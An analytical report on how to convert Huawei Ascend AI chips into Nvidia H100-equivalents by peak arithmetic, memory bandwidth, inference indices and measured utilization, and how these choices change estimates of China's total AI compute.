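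The gaps in compute and bandwidth narrow over time because Chinese memory makers are expanding from a very small base. Their growth alone would cut both gaps to less than a sixth of their 2026 size. But Nvidia's chips are improving too, and the ratio of their compute per gigabyte of memory to that of Huawei's chips will more than triple between 2026 and 2028. Together, these two effects halve the compute gap and shrink the bandwidth gap by slightly more than half.

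Within each year, the bandwidth gap is about a third of the compute gap. Epoch AI attributes this to the "memory wall", the long-standing tendency of memory to improve more slowly than arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's older study *Trends in machine learning hardware*, arithmetic speed doubled about every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth about every 4.1. At those rates, a company four years behind would have chips with 30% of the leader's arithmetic speed but 51% of its bandwidth. The 950DT fits this pattern fairly well, with 23% of the B300's FP8 rate and 50% of its bandwidth.

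The pattern may not last. Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, has 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, 2.75 times as much as the B300, and its 4-bit arithmetic is about 2.6 times as fast. Because these gains are similar, being behind would lower Huawei's Nvidia-equivalent total by about as much on either measure.

Huawei looks stronger in bandwidth partly because Epoch AI assumes the company makes the 96-gigabyte 950DT. The 144-gigabyte version has the same bandwidth, but Huawei could build a third fewer of them. If Huawei made that version instead, Nvidia's lead in 2026 would grow from 71 to about 107 times in bandwidth and from 200 to about 300 times in compute.

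The figures for 2028 are less certain. Most of Nvidia's output that year should be the Rubin Ultra chip, for which Epoch AI assumes a bandwidth of 31 terabytes per second but considers 22 to 41 possible. If Nvidia sold only that chip and nothing else changed, it would lead Huawei in bandwidth by a factor of 23 to 42. Huawei's figures could also change. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei presented an accelerated chip roadmap in September 2026.

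The choice of measure matters less for Huawei's whole 2026 output than these ratios suggest. At the announced specifications, the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects have the bandwidth of about 1.15 million H100s. Nvidia's output has the bandwidth of about 20 million H100s, assuming it has 71 times the bandwidth of the 240,000 950DTs. Nvidia's output would then be about 18 times Huawei's by bandwidth, compared with 26 times by compute. The choice matters less because half of the Ascends are 950PRs, which gain nothing from being converted by bandwidth instead of compute.

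### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Inference performance depends on arithmetic speed, memory capacity and the links between chips, as well as memory bandwidth. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that accounts for arithmetic speed, memory and communication between chips. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain that the index was introduced because inference performance can improve far more from one chip to the next than arithmetic speed suggests.

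Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes how the index works. Its unit is the GB300, the version of the B300 that Nvidia builds into racks of 72. Li models how each system would handle the same agentic workloads, in which a model works through a long task in many steps and often calls on other software. Three quantities describe the result:

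throughput per chip = requests served at once per chip × output speed per request

Serving more requests at once usually raises throughput but slows each answer, as in the example of the 910C with its memory full. A comparison therefore has to use the same workload for both chips.

Li estimates that a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 on these workloads. Its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast, and it has 2.4 times the memory bandwidth and 3.6 times the memory, so none of these explains the difference by itself.

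Modest advantages in each specification can combine to produce such a large overall advantage. Suppose a model's weights take up 600 GB. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, which leaves only 5 GB per chip for users' conversations. A server with eight B300s has 213 GB left per chip, about 43 times as much. A rack of 72 B300s needs to store the weights only once, so it has 280 GB left per chip. The newer chips can therefore serve many more users at once and reuse each fetched weight far more often. Operators can also spread a model over several H100 servers, which frees memory but sends more of the traffic over a slower network.

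Links between chips account for a smaller part of the gain. Li estimates that a GB300 in a 72-chip rack has about 1.9 times the inference capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server, although the silicon is the same. That leaves a B300 with about 13 times the capacity of an H100 when both are in eight-chip servers.

The roofline model can include links by adding a third limit, which is link bandwidth multiplied by the operations performed for each byte sent to other chips. Epoch AI lists the GB300's link bandwidth as 0.9 terabytes per second in each direction within the rack and 0.1 outside it. To stay at its 16-bit peak of 2,500 TFLOPS, the chip must perform about 2,800 operations for every byte it sends within the rack and 25,000 for every byte it sends outside it. A model spread over more than eight chips therefore runs much better in a rack of 72 than across separate servers.

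An index of this kind could rate Huawei's Ascend 910C well above an H100, even though the 910C is weaker in both arithmetic and bandwidth. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 of these chips at 0.4 terabytes per second each. A 910C needs to perform only about 2,000 operations per byte sent, fewer than a GB300, because its arithmetic is slower. If the system stored the same 600 GB model once, each chip would have 126 GB left for conversations, 25 times as much as in the H100 server. Even a score of 0.1 GB300 would make a 910C worth 2.5 H100s.

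Compared with a GB300, though, the 910C has 31% of the 8-bit throughput, 40% of the bandwidth and 45% of the free memory in this example, and it has no 4-bit arithmetic. So the index could make Huawei look stronger against the H100 and still leave it far behind Nvidia's current products. Reporting the score only in H100-equivalents would hide that gap.

Huawei's newest system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is harder to assess. It connects up to 8,192 chips at 1.0 terabyte per second each, but Epoch AI explains that this is the rate at which a chip can send data into a shared network. Data for a distant chip passes through several stages, any of which can be congested. Huawei doesn't publish how much data can cross from one half of the system to the other, a figure analysts would need to model its performance.

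Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to chip sales. It finds that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A country whose stock grew 2.6-fold on both measures would have kept its share of the world's 8-bit computing capacity but lost 43% of its share of inference capacity. So although converting by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic usually raises the Nvidia-equivalent total for China's chips, converting by a full model of inference may lower it, depending on how many of those chips work in large, well-connected systems.

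### Prefill, training and the choice of workload

The main objection to converting by bandwidth is that it ignores work limited by arithmetic speed. The H20 counts as 1.2 H100s by bandwidth, but matching one H100's peak FP8 throughput for training would take almost seven H20s. A national total in bandwidth units is therefore a poor guide to how large a model a country could train. Bandwidth still matters somewhat for training, because developers now use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates large amounts of text and learns from the results. Generating that text is decode, which fast memory speeds up.

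Prefill is also a large part of agentic work, since a model may have to process a long history again at each step. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which the companies WEKA and Nebius ran eight B300s on real coding sessions. When the server kept context only in HBM, 60% of its prefill work was reprocessing earlier text. Adding shared flash storage for that context raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold. The chip's specifications did not change, so a conversion factor based on arithmetic or bandwidth would not have reflected the improvement.

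An index that covers both stages avoids some of these problems but depends on the workload its author chooses. NVIDIA reports that in one test each GB300 supported 57.5 AI agents at once and each H200 supported 1.4, a ratio of 41. An H200 is at least as capable as an H100, so on the same workload it should trail the GB300 by no more than the H100's 25-fold gap in Li's index. The two figures must reflect different tasks, speed requirements or software.

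Researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Imperial College London object to ranking chips by any single number. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) introduces their benchmark, which maps cost, speed and accuracy for different tasks because the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest. Buyers can use this map directly, but anyone adding up a country's chips still needs one number per chip and has to choose a workload to get it.

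A chip's Nvidia-equivalent value also depends on how an operator combines it with other chips. As the essay *the case for more fine grained tracking of compute for ai* explains, an operator can get more work out of the same hardware by assigning prefill to one group of chips and decode to another. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode, so it makes sense to convert the 950PR by arithmetic throughput and the 950DT by memory bandwidth.

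At the announced specifications, the 750,000 950PRs that Epoch AI expects for 2026 would do as much prefill work as about 379,000 H100s, and the 320,000 950DTs would do as much decode work as about 382,000. A workload that takes H100s as long in prefill as in decode would use both groups almost fully, and for that workload the 950s together equal about 760,000 H100e. Converting all of them by arithmetic throughput gives 540,000, and by memory bandwidth 740,000.

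## Converting by measured throughput and utilization

Converting chips by arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth assumes that Ascend and Nvidia chips reach the same share of their specifications in real work. If they don't, an analyst can correct the peak factor with the ratio of the two shares:

effective factor = peak factor × (Ascend utilization ÷ Nvidia utilization on the same task)

Suppose a developer trains the same model on both chips, and the 910C reaches 30% of its peak while the H100 reaches 40%. The 910C's conversion factor falls from 0.79 to 0.79 × 30 ÷ 40 = 0.59 H100e, so a thousand 910Cs do the work of 590 H100s instead of 790. If the two percentages were swapped, the factor would rise to 1.05.

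### How utilization is calculated

The usual measure is model FLOPs utilization, or MFU:

MFU = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ peak operations per second

Engineers measure tokens per second and calculate the operations per token from the model's design. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, counts two operations per active parameter for inference and six for training, plus a term for attention that grows with the length of the text. Training takes more operations because the chip must also calculate how to change each weight.

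If both chips run the same model, the operations per token cancel out, and the effective factor is the Ascend's tokens per second divided by the Nvidia chip's. Analysts need utilization mainly when a company has published an Ascend utilization percentage without a matching Nvidia run. They then have to take the Nvidia percentage from another source, and the two may not be comparable.

Papers often calculate utilization against different peaks. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a paper on training with Ascend systems, uses about 353 TFLOPS, the peak for 24 of Huawei's cores counting only their matrix units. Including the vector units raises the peak to 376 TFLOPS and lowers every utilization figure by 6%. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) trains in 4 bits but divides by the 16-bit peak. On that basis, a GB300 running at 20% of its 4-bit peak would show 120% utilization.

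Companies also differ in which periods they include when they calculate utilization. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for a training run in its steady state and 18% with the slow periods after restarts included. Using one figure instead of the other changes the conversion factor by about a seventh.

MFU is a poor guide to decode performance. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains that a chip waiting for memory can look fully busy while its MFU falls. A low MFU during decode may only mean that the work needs little arithmetic.

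### The claim that a 910C gives 60% of an H100

The most quoted measured factor for the 910C comes from an early 2025 Tom's Hardware article, *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100*. The article attributes the figure to DeepSeek researchers and limits it to inference. It doesn't give the model, number format, batch size, number of chips, or either chip's speed in tokens per second. It adds that hand-written code could make the 910C more efficient, so it doesn't present 60% as a ceiling.

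The article also quotes "DeepSeek's Yuchen Jin" on the unreliability of Chinese chips in long training runs, but Jin appears to have been a co-founder of Hyperbolic, an American cloud company, not a DeepSeek employee. Some of the article may therefore be second-hand.

Without the test conditions, the 60% could mean very different things about Huawei's software:

| If the test compared | Specification factor | Implied Ascend efficiency relative to the H100 |
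|---|---|---|
| INT8 with FP8, limited by arithmetic | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Decode, limited by memory bandwidth | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 16-bit on the 910C with FP8 on the H100, limited by arithmetic | 0.39 | 1.5 |

Later, CSIS still presented the 0.6 figure as a result for inference, but McGuire used it more broadly to judge TPP, which analysts apply to all kinds of work. The original claim doesn't support using 0.6 for training or for the 950 series.

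The 0.6 figure is already a ratio of measured performance, so multiplying it by the peak factor (0.79 × 0.6 = 0.47) would count the difference in peak speed twice.

### Huawei's training runs

Huawei has published utilization for two large training runs. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports over 52% on 8,192 Ascend chips for a dense model, which uses all 135 billion of its parameters for every token. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30.0% on about 6,000 chips for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 39 billion of its 718 billion parameters per token. Both runs probably used the 910B, since the chips in the first had 64 gigabytes of memory and Huawei designed the second model by simulating a 910B cluster.

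A mixture of experts is harder to run efficiently because the chips constantly send tokens to one another and some experts receive more work than others. If an analyst compared both results with 40% utilization on Nvidia chips, the 910B's peak factor of 0.32 would become 0.42 for the dense model and 0.24 for the mixture of experts. Each factor would be sound only if the 40% were measured on the same model, and Huawei published no Nvidia results for either model.

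Software accounts for much of the second result. The Pangu Team started at 18.9% utilization on about 4,000 chips. It raised that figure by 58.7%, to about 30%, by saving memory more selectively, overlapping communication with computation, reducing delays caused by the host processors and merging small operations. A conversion factor based on the earlier figure would have undervalued the same hardware by more than a third.

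The 30% utilization figure also depends on how the team counted operations. The team reports 1.46 million tokens per second, or about 243 per chip. At six operations per token for each of the 39 billion active parameters, each chip performs 57 TFLOPS. That would be 30% of a 190 TFLOPS peak, but even the slowest 910B is rated at 280 TFLOPS. The team probably included attention and other work that this formula leaves out. Using the formula, utilization would be between 14% and 20%, depending on the model of 910B.

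*Beam Model Technical Report* uses that short formula and leaves out attention, which made up only about 2% of the operations in its training run. Dividing Huawei's 30% by Beam's 21% would therefore reflect differences in how operations were counted as much as differences between the training systems.

### Serving DeepSeek-R1 on CloudMatrix 384

The best public comparison of the 910C with the H100 is for inference. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system and compared the speeds they measured with published H100 results from SGLang, an open-source project, and published H800 results from DeepSeek.

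| Stage | 910C (tokens/s per chip) | Nvidia result | Nvidia (tokens/s per chip) | 910C ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, default | 5,655 | H100, SGLang | 6,288 | 0.90 |
| Prefill, ideal load balance | 6,688 | H100, SGLang | 7,417 | 0.90 |
| Prefill, ideal load balance | 6,688 | H800, DeepSeek profile | 7,839 | 0.85 |
| Prefill, default | 5,655 | H800, DeepSeek blog | 4,026 | 1.40 |
| Decode | 1,943 | H100, SGLang | 2,172 | 0.89 |
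| Decode | 1,943 | H800, DeepSeek profile | 2,325 | 0.84 |
| Decode | 1,943 | H800, DeepSeek blog | 1,850 | 1.05 |

The paper's headline prefill speed of 6,688 tokens per second is a projection that assumes every expert receives exactly its share of the tokens. Huawei measured 5,655. The H100 gains about as much from the same assumption, so the 910C-to-H100 ratio stays at 0.90 whether both speeds are ideal or both are measured. Dividing the 910C's ideal speed by the H100's measured speed would give 1.06.

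In both stages, the 910C processed more tokens per second for each TFLOPS of peak compute than the H100. In prefill it processed 3.76, against 3.18 for the H100, a relative utilization of 1.18. Multiplying that by the peak factor of 0.76 that the paper's figures imply gives 0.90 again, so on these numbers, correcting for utilization raises the Ascend's value.

The 0.9 ratio may overstate the 910C's performance. Huawei's engineers tuned their own system but compared it with other people's results. In decode, the 910C served 96 requests at a time and the H100 served 128, so the H100 took slightly longer per token (about 56 milliseconds against 49). Both decode figures assume that the model correctly predicts an extra token 70% of the time. The 910C's per-chip speeds also benefit from Huawei's fast network, so they wouldn't carry over to 910Cs in ordinary eight-chip servers.

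The conversion depends heavily on the test settings. With 4,096-token prompts, Zuo and colleagues measured 1,943 tokens per second with a limit of 50 milliseconds per token, 974 with a limit of 30, and 538 with a limit of 15. With shorter prompts and a 50-millisecond limit, they measured 2,733. Dividing the slowest and fastest of these speeds by the same H100 result would make one 910C worth 0.25 or 1.26 H100s, respectively.

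Two months later, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reported 2,400 tokens per second per chip at 50 milliseconds per token, almost a quarter more. That would be 1.10 times SGLang's H100 figure, but that figure was several months old by then, and Huawei Cloud served 120 requests per chip with about 3,000 tokens each.

### SemiAnalysis on the 950PR and 950DT

SemiAnalysis has tested Huawei's newer chips itself, but its published measurements are more useful for understanding the hardware than for converting chip counts into Nvidia equivalents. Shan and Patel ran small test programs on a 950PR to find out how it is built. One program followed a chain of memory addresses on an increasing number of the chip's vector cores. Each step took 182 nanoseconds with 56 copies running at once and 391 with 64, which suggests that the last eight had to wait for a free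 core. A total of 56 vector cores would be consistent with 28 matrix cores, since each matrix core has two vector cores.

This confirms the core count behind the chip's lower peak factor of about 0.4 H100e, but it doesn't show how much of that peak a real model can use.

Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, examined a recording of DeepSeek V4 generating tokens on the 950DT, with the work split 16 ways. Huawei's software ran many operations at the same time. For example, it ran the expert that every token uses entirely while the other experts were running. They concluded that Huawei had working, optimized software on the day DeepSeek released the model, when AMD's barely ran. This is evidence against a large standing penalty for Ascend software, at least for models that Huawei prepares for in advance. They plan to compare the 950DT directly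 with the H200 and B200 using the same test program.

Huawei's own benchmarks for V4 give the time for one round of decoding, which has to be converted to tokens per second before anyone can compare them. A round can produce several tokens if the model's guesses are right. A 40-millisecond round gives each user about 43 tokens per second if it yields 1.7 tokens on average, and about 63 if it yields 2.5. Users have to supply the average for their own workload.

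The same report shows that better software raised the B200's output per megawatt from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second in the six weeks after V4's release, with the speed for each user held constant. If an Ascend chip's speed hadn't changed over that period, its B200 equivalent would have fallen by about 40%. AMD's MI355X improved more than 100-fold in less than a month, though it was almost unusable at the start.

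### Why summed peak is not delivered throughput

CloudMatrix 384 looks strongest in comparisons of whole systems. According to Patel and colleagues, its 300 PFLOPS at 16 bits is almost double the total for the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's single-rack system of 72 Blackwell chips. It also has 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth. But it uses 5.3 times as many chips and draws 4.1 times the power, or about 2.5 times as much per operation. It fills 16 racks and uses 6,912 optical transceivers to connect its chips.

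Adding up the chips' peaks assumes that every chip always has work to do. In training, engineers often split a model's layers among groups of chips, and each group has to wait for data from the one before it. *Pangu Ultra* gives the share of time lost this way:

idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + n)

Here p is the number of groups in the chain and n is the number of small batches it processes per training step. Huawei used eight groups and started with an idle share of about 30%, which corresponds to 16 batches. Doubling the chips without increasing the total data per step would leave eight batches for each chain and raise the idle share to 47%. Huawei reduced its idle share to 6.8% by giving each group several thinner slices of the model.

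During inference, uneven loads on the experts reduce CloudMatrix 384's prefill speed by about 15%, from an ideal 6,688 tokens per second to 5,655. In decode, sending tokens to the experts and collecting the results takes about 36% of the time, even on Huawei's fast network, according to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod*.

A system with more but weaker chips has to split the work into more pieces, which makes it more prone to these losses. If CloudMatrix 384 reached 30% of its peak in training and Nvidia's rack reached 40%, Huawei's lead would shrink from about 1.7 times to 1.25 times.

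Customers may get less out of the hardware than Huawei's engineers do. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes two attempts to move existing work from Nvidia chips to Ascend 910s, one that judges language models' answers and one that tests models on medical images. Both ran into many failures and hard limits, which the paper attributes to the chip, its compiler and Huawei's software rather than the models. Results from Huawei and DeepSeek are therefore closer to what the chips can do than to what an average owner gets.

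### Four Huawei chips to one GB300

A transcript of a private talk between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and potential investors leaked in July 2026. According to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), Liang said DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he called equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. Cunningham interprets "B-series" as the GB300. Liang mentioned Huawei's 950 series but did not name a test or workload behind the comparison.

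The specifications give these numbers of Huawei chips per GB300. The ranges for the 950DT cover its different grades.

| Measure | 910C | 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Memory capacity | 2.3 | 2.0–3.0 |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 3.2 | 4.6–5.9 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 3.2 | 4.8–6.2 |
| TPP | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| 4-bit arithmetic on the GB300, best available format on the Ascend | 9.6 | 7.5–9.6 |

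Four to one is therefore a reasonable middle value. It undervalues Huawei's chips for work limited by memory and overvalues them for work limited by arithmetic. At that ratio, each Huawei chip is worth about 0.63 H100e by peak 8-bit throughput, more than the 0.41 to 0.52 that the 950DT's specification gives.

Cunningham also modelled delivered performance, and estimated that a GB300 does the work of 2.9 to 3.3 950DTs in inference and eight to ten Ascends in training the largest models. The gap is wider in training because slow communication, failures and recovery time add to the difference in arithmetic speed. On those estimates, Liang's 16,000 chips would equal roughly 5,000 GB300s for serving users but only 1,600 to 2,000 for training.

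The training ratio is much less certain. Cunningham's evidence for Ascend utilization is the 30% from Huawei's Pangu run, which probably used an older chip. In his estimate for another Chinese training run, he also had to assume what share of the elapsed time produced progress, and he allowed for a range of 40% to 75%. Steady-state MFU excludes unproductive time, so a correction for training needs a third term, the ratio of productive time on the two systems. If an Ascend cluster made progress 60% of the time and an Nvidia cluster 90%, the factor would fall by another third.

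### DeepSeek's live traffic

On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). DeepSeek said the code was already handling large-scale user traffic (第一财经, *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*, 2026), but DeepSeek didn't say what share of its traffic runs on Huawei's chips.

DeepSeek also published speeds for the 950DT next to those of an unnamed competitor. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, thinks the competitor is Nvidia's B200 or GB200, because DeepSeek's code lists that generation of Nvidia chips as a requirement. At 80% load and off-peak prices, each 950DT earned 117.9 yuan an hour and each competing chip 318.1, a ratio of 0.37. Revenue is a fair summary of useful output here because the tokens sold from both chips come from the same model.

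The other ratios come from two Chinese news sites, 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) and 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*:

| Measure | 950DT ÷ competitor |
|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic | 0.18 |
| Prefill throughput | 0.33 |
| Revenue per chip-hour | 0.37 |
| Decode throughput | 0.42 |
| Speed of a single answer with few users | 0.94 |

Per unit of peak arithmetic, the 950DT therefore produced about twice as much as its competitor. This is unsurprising for decode, because the 950DT has about half of a B200's memory bandwidth, which is close to the measured 0.42. The prefill result is more surprising, because arithmetic usually limits prefill.

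DeepSeek's figures for FlashMLA, its software for calculating attention, show how utilization changes the conversion factor. In prefill, 赵 reports 425 TFLOPS on the Ascend 950 and 1,350 on the B200, a ratio of 0.31. DeepSeek puts the Ascend's utilization at 98.5%, which implies a peak of about 432 TFLOPS, consistent with the 16-bit peak of the matrix units in a 32-core 950. The B200's 16-bit peak is about 2,250 TFLOPS, so its utilization was 60%. Multiplying the peak factor of 0.19 by 98.5 ÷ 60 gives 0.31. Attention is a large part of the work for prompts as long as DeepSeek's, but not all of it, and software for the B200 may have more room to improve.

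The gap between the two chips also depends on the number of users. 钛媒体 puts it at 7% with eight users and 64% with 256. With few users, neither chip has enough work to run at full capacity. For a company that wants to serve as many people as possible, the ratio at 256 users is the relevant one.

DeepSeek's prefill speed on Ascend chips depends heavily on whether cached text is counted. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives 26,030 tokens per second per chip without cached text and 929,600 with it. Prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens, and the system had already processed and stored 97.2% of that text. Comparing the larger figure with an Nvidia result that leaves out cached text would overstate the Ascend's relative speed 36-fold.

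Overall, about 2.7 950DTs did the work of one competing Nvidia chip, a somewhat better ratio for Huawei than Liang's four to one. However, the two ratios refer to different Nvidia chips, and DeepSeek's live result depends on large systems. 卜 reports in *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架* that DeepSeek uses ordinary eight-chip machines for prefill but groups of 64 to 128 chips for decode.

Converting the 950DT's value of 0.37 B200s into H100s would need a third measurement. A B200 is worth about 2.3 H100s by peak 8-bit throughput, which would make the 950DT worth 0.84 H100e. Li's index suggests that Blackwell chips are worth many times more than 2.3 H100s on long agentic tasks like DeepSeek's, which would also raise the 950DT's value in H100s.

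### Why most estimators leave utilization out

Estimators such as Epoch AI say that Ascends probably fall further short of their specifications than Nvidia chips do, but they don't quantify the difference. Doing so would require results from both chips with the same model, settings and date, and few such comparisons exist. Most of the available results come from Huawei, which sells the chips, or from DeepSeek, which has put months of work into making them run well.

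The correction would also make China's estimated computing power rise whenever Huawei improved its software and fall whenever Nvidia improved its own, even if China's stock of chips stayed the same. And because that stock does many kinds of work, an estimator would have to guess how much of it goes to training, prefill and decode before choosing a utilization ratio for each.

It is unclear even whether measured performance should raise or lower the peak factor. For 910C inference, the measured factors range from DeepSeek's undocumented 0.6 to Huawei's 0.9, on either side of the peak factor of 0.79. For training, most analysts expect the true factor to be lower than the peak factor, but nobody has published results from training the same large model on both companies' chips.

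## Estimates of China's total AI compute under different conversions

Most published estimates of China's AI compute convert chips by peak operations per second. Huawei's Ascend chips make up about a quarter of the broadest public count, so changing only their conversion factor moves that total by roughly a tenth. Converting by memory bandwidth instead doubles the estimate of compute inside China, mainly because Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s.

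### The main totals

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, converts four groups of chips with Epoch AI's 8-bit method and adds them up. The total is about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Group | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
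| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The first three groups are in China and total about 1.8 million H100e. The estimate covers smuggling and Ascend production up to the end of 2025, though the counts for some smaller Chinese chipmakers stop in mid-2025. It leaves out pending orders for Nvidia's H200 and doesn't subtract chips that have burned out.

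The range for the total is probably too wide. Its ends are close to the sums of the four lower limits (1.75 million) and the four upper limits (4.8 million), so the total would reach either end only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a 90% range would be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million.

Huawei's 600,000 910B chips and 650,000 910C chips provide 701,000 of the 904,000 H100e of Chinese-made chips. Nine other companies sold almost as many chips, about 1.2 million, but these add only about 204,000 H100e. The largest of the nine, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, sold 470,000 chips worth 0.15 H100e each. Huawei accounts for about half of Chinese-made chips by count and more than three quarters by peak operations.

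Nick Corvino took the opposite approach in ChinaTalk a day later, starting from the work that Chinese AI models do. He estimated that serving users and training models takes at least 558,000 H100e, including about 128,000 for training. He then assumed that China uses only 20% of its fleet at any time, which gives a total of 2.8 million H100e.

The two articles agree almost exactly, and ChinaTalk reports that the writers compared notes only after finishing. But the agreement depends on the 20% figure. At 15% the second estimate would be 3.7 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The 558,000 figure already allows for chips serving users at 55% of capacity, so the second step implies that four fifths of China's compute is in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not yet online. That seems high for a country short of chips. The second estimate also can't be used to test the Ascend conversion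 factor, because it is calculated from computing work rather than chip counts.

Epoch AI estimates the compute added each year instead of a cumulative total. Its estimates for Huawei, 180,000 H100e in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025, add up to 710,000. This is close to ChinaTalk's figure for Huawei because ChinaTalk took its Ascend counts from Epoch AI. Huawei's chip count rose 1.8-fold from 2024 to 2025, but its H100e rose 2.9-fold because the mix shifted to the more powerful 910C. In Epoch AI's breakdown, the 910B's contribution fell from 140,000 to 70,000 H100e, while the 910C's rose from 40,000 to 460,000.

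Epoch AI also estimates where the world's chips end up, using customs records and domestic production figures. Its *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk puts China's share at more than an eighth of a world total of 20 million H100e, but this includes chips abroad. The 1.8 million H100e inside China are 9% of that total, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate.

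### Huawei's stock at the end of 2025

The table applies the conversion factors to ChinaTalk's figures of 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. It uses 320 TFLOPS and 1.6 terabytes per second for the 910B, and 781 TFLOPS and 3.2 terabytes per second for the 910C.

| Conversion | 910B (H100e) | 910C (H100e) | Total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak rates in matching formats, or TPP | 194,000 | 513,000 | 707,000 |
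| 16-bit on the Ascend against FP8 on the H100 | 97,000 | 257,000 | 354,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 287,000 | 621,000 | 907,000 |
| Measured inference speed | – | 390,000–585,000 | – |

The highest total for the same chips is 2.6 times the lowest. ChinaTalk's own total of 701,000 differs slightly from the first row because it counts a 910B as 0.34 H100e and a 910C as 0.77. The lowest total, 354,000, is the lower limit for FP8 training. The bandwidth total of 907,000 applies to decode with few users per chip and assumes that every 910B has the faster memory. If they all had the slower memory, the total would be 764,000.

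The last row uses the two published comparisons for the 910C: the undocumented 0.6 attributed to DeepSeek and Huawei's own 0.9. Neither applies to the 910B, so there is no measured total for the whole stock.

ChinaTalk's national estimate of 2.8 million H100e becomes 2.5 million with the lowest of the three complete totals for Huawei's chips and 3.05 million with the highest. These results mix units because they change the conversion only for Huawei's chips. The next table therefore also adjusts the other chips inside China where their specifications make a clear difference.

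| Chips in China | Peak 8-bit (H100e) | FP8 only (H100e) | Memory bandwidth (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 224,000 | 224,000 | 1,786,000 |
| Other legal imports | 239,000 | 189,000 | 239,000 (not adjusted) |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 452,000 | 452,000 (not adjusted) |
| Huawei Ascend | 701,000 | 354,000 | 907,000 |
| Other Chinese chips | 204,000 | 204,000 (not adjusted) | 204,000 (not adjusted) |
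| **Total** | **1.8 million** | **1.4 million** | **3.6 million** |

In the FP8 column, the A100 and the A800, its version for the Chinese market, count for half as much because, like the 910C, they have no FP8 mode. The total is probably still too high, since some of the other Chinese chips must lack FP8 too.

The total in the bandwidth column is twice the total in the first column, and nearly 90% of the increase comes from the H20. Estimates of how many users China could serve therefore depend more on the conversion used for this Nvidia chip than on the one used for Huawei's chips.

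Whether Huawei or Nvidia supplies more of China's compute also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source, at least by rated operations per second, but cautions that this may not reflect real performance. In ChinaTalk's figures, Huawei's 701,000 H100e exceed the 441,000 that Nvidia sold legally. Adding smuggled chips, nearly all of them Nvidia's, raises the 441,000 to roughly 890,000. Nvidia's H20s alone have about twice the total bandwidth of Huawei's whole stock. Huawei's lead is best supported for new legal sales, since Nvidia's official exports had paused.

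### Huawei's and Nvidia's output in 2026

The same recalculation works for Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of 880,000 H100e, which covers 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs. Comparing Huawei with Nvidia also requires knowing Nvidia's mix of chips, because changing the conversion changes Nvidia's total too.

Epoch AI says that Nvidia's 5.9 million chips, worth 23 million H100e, are mainly B300s and Rubins, but it gives no split. It describes its measure as TPP in the main text and as dense FP8 throughput in a note. Both measures give the same total for Huawei, but a B300 counts for 50% more by TPP than by FP8 throughput.

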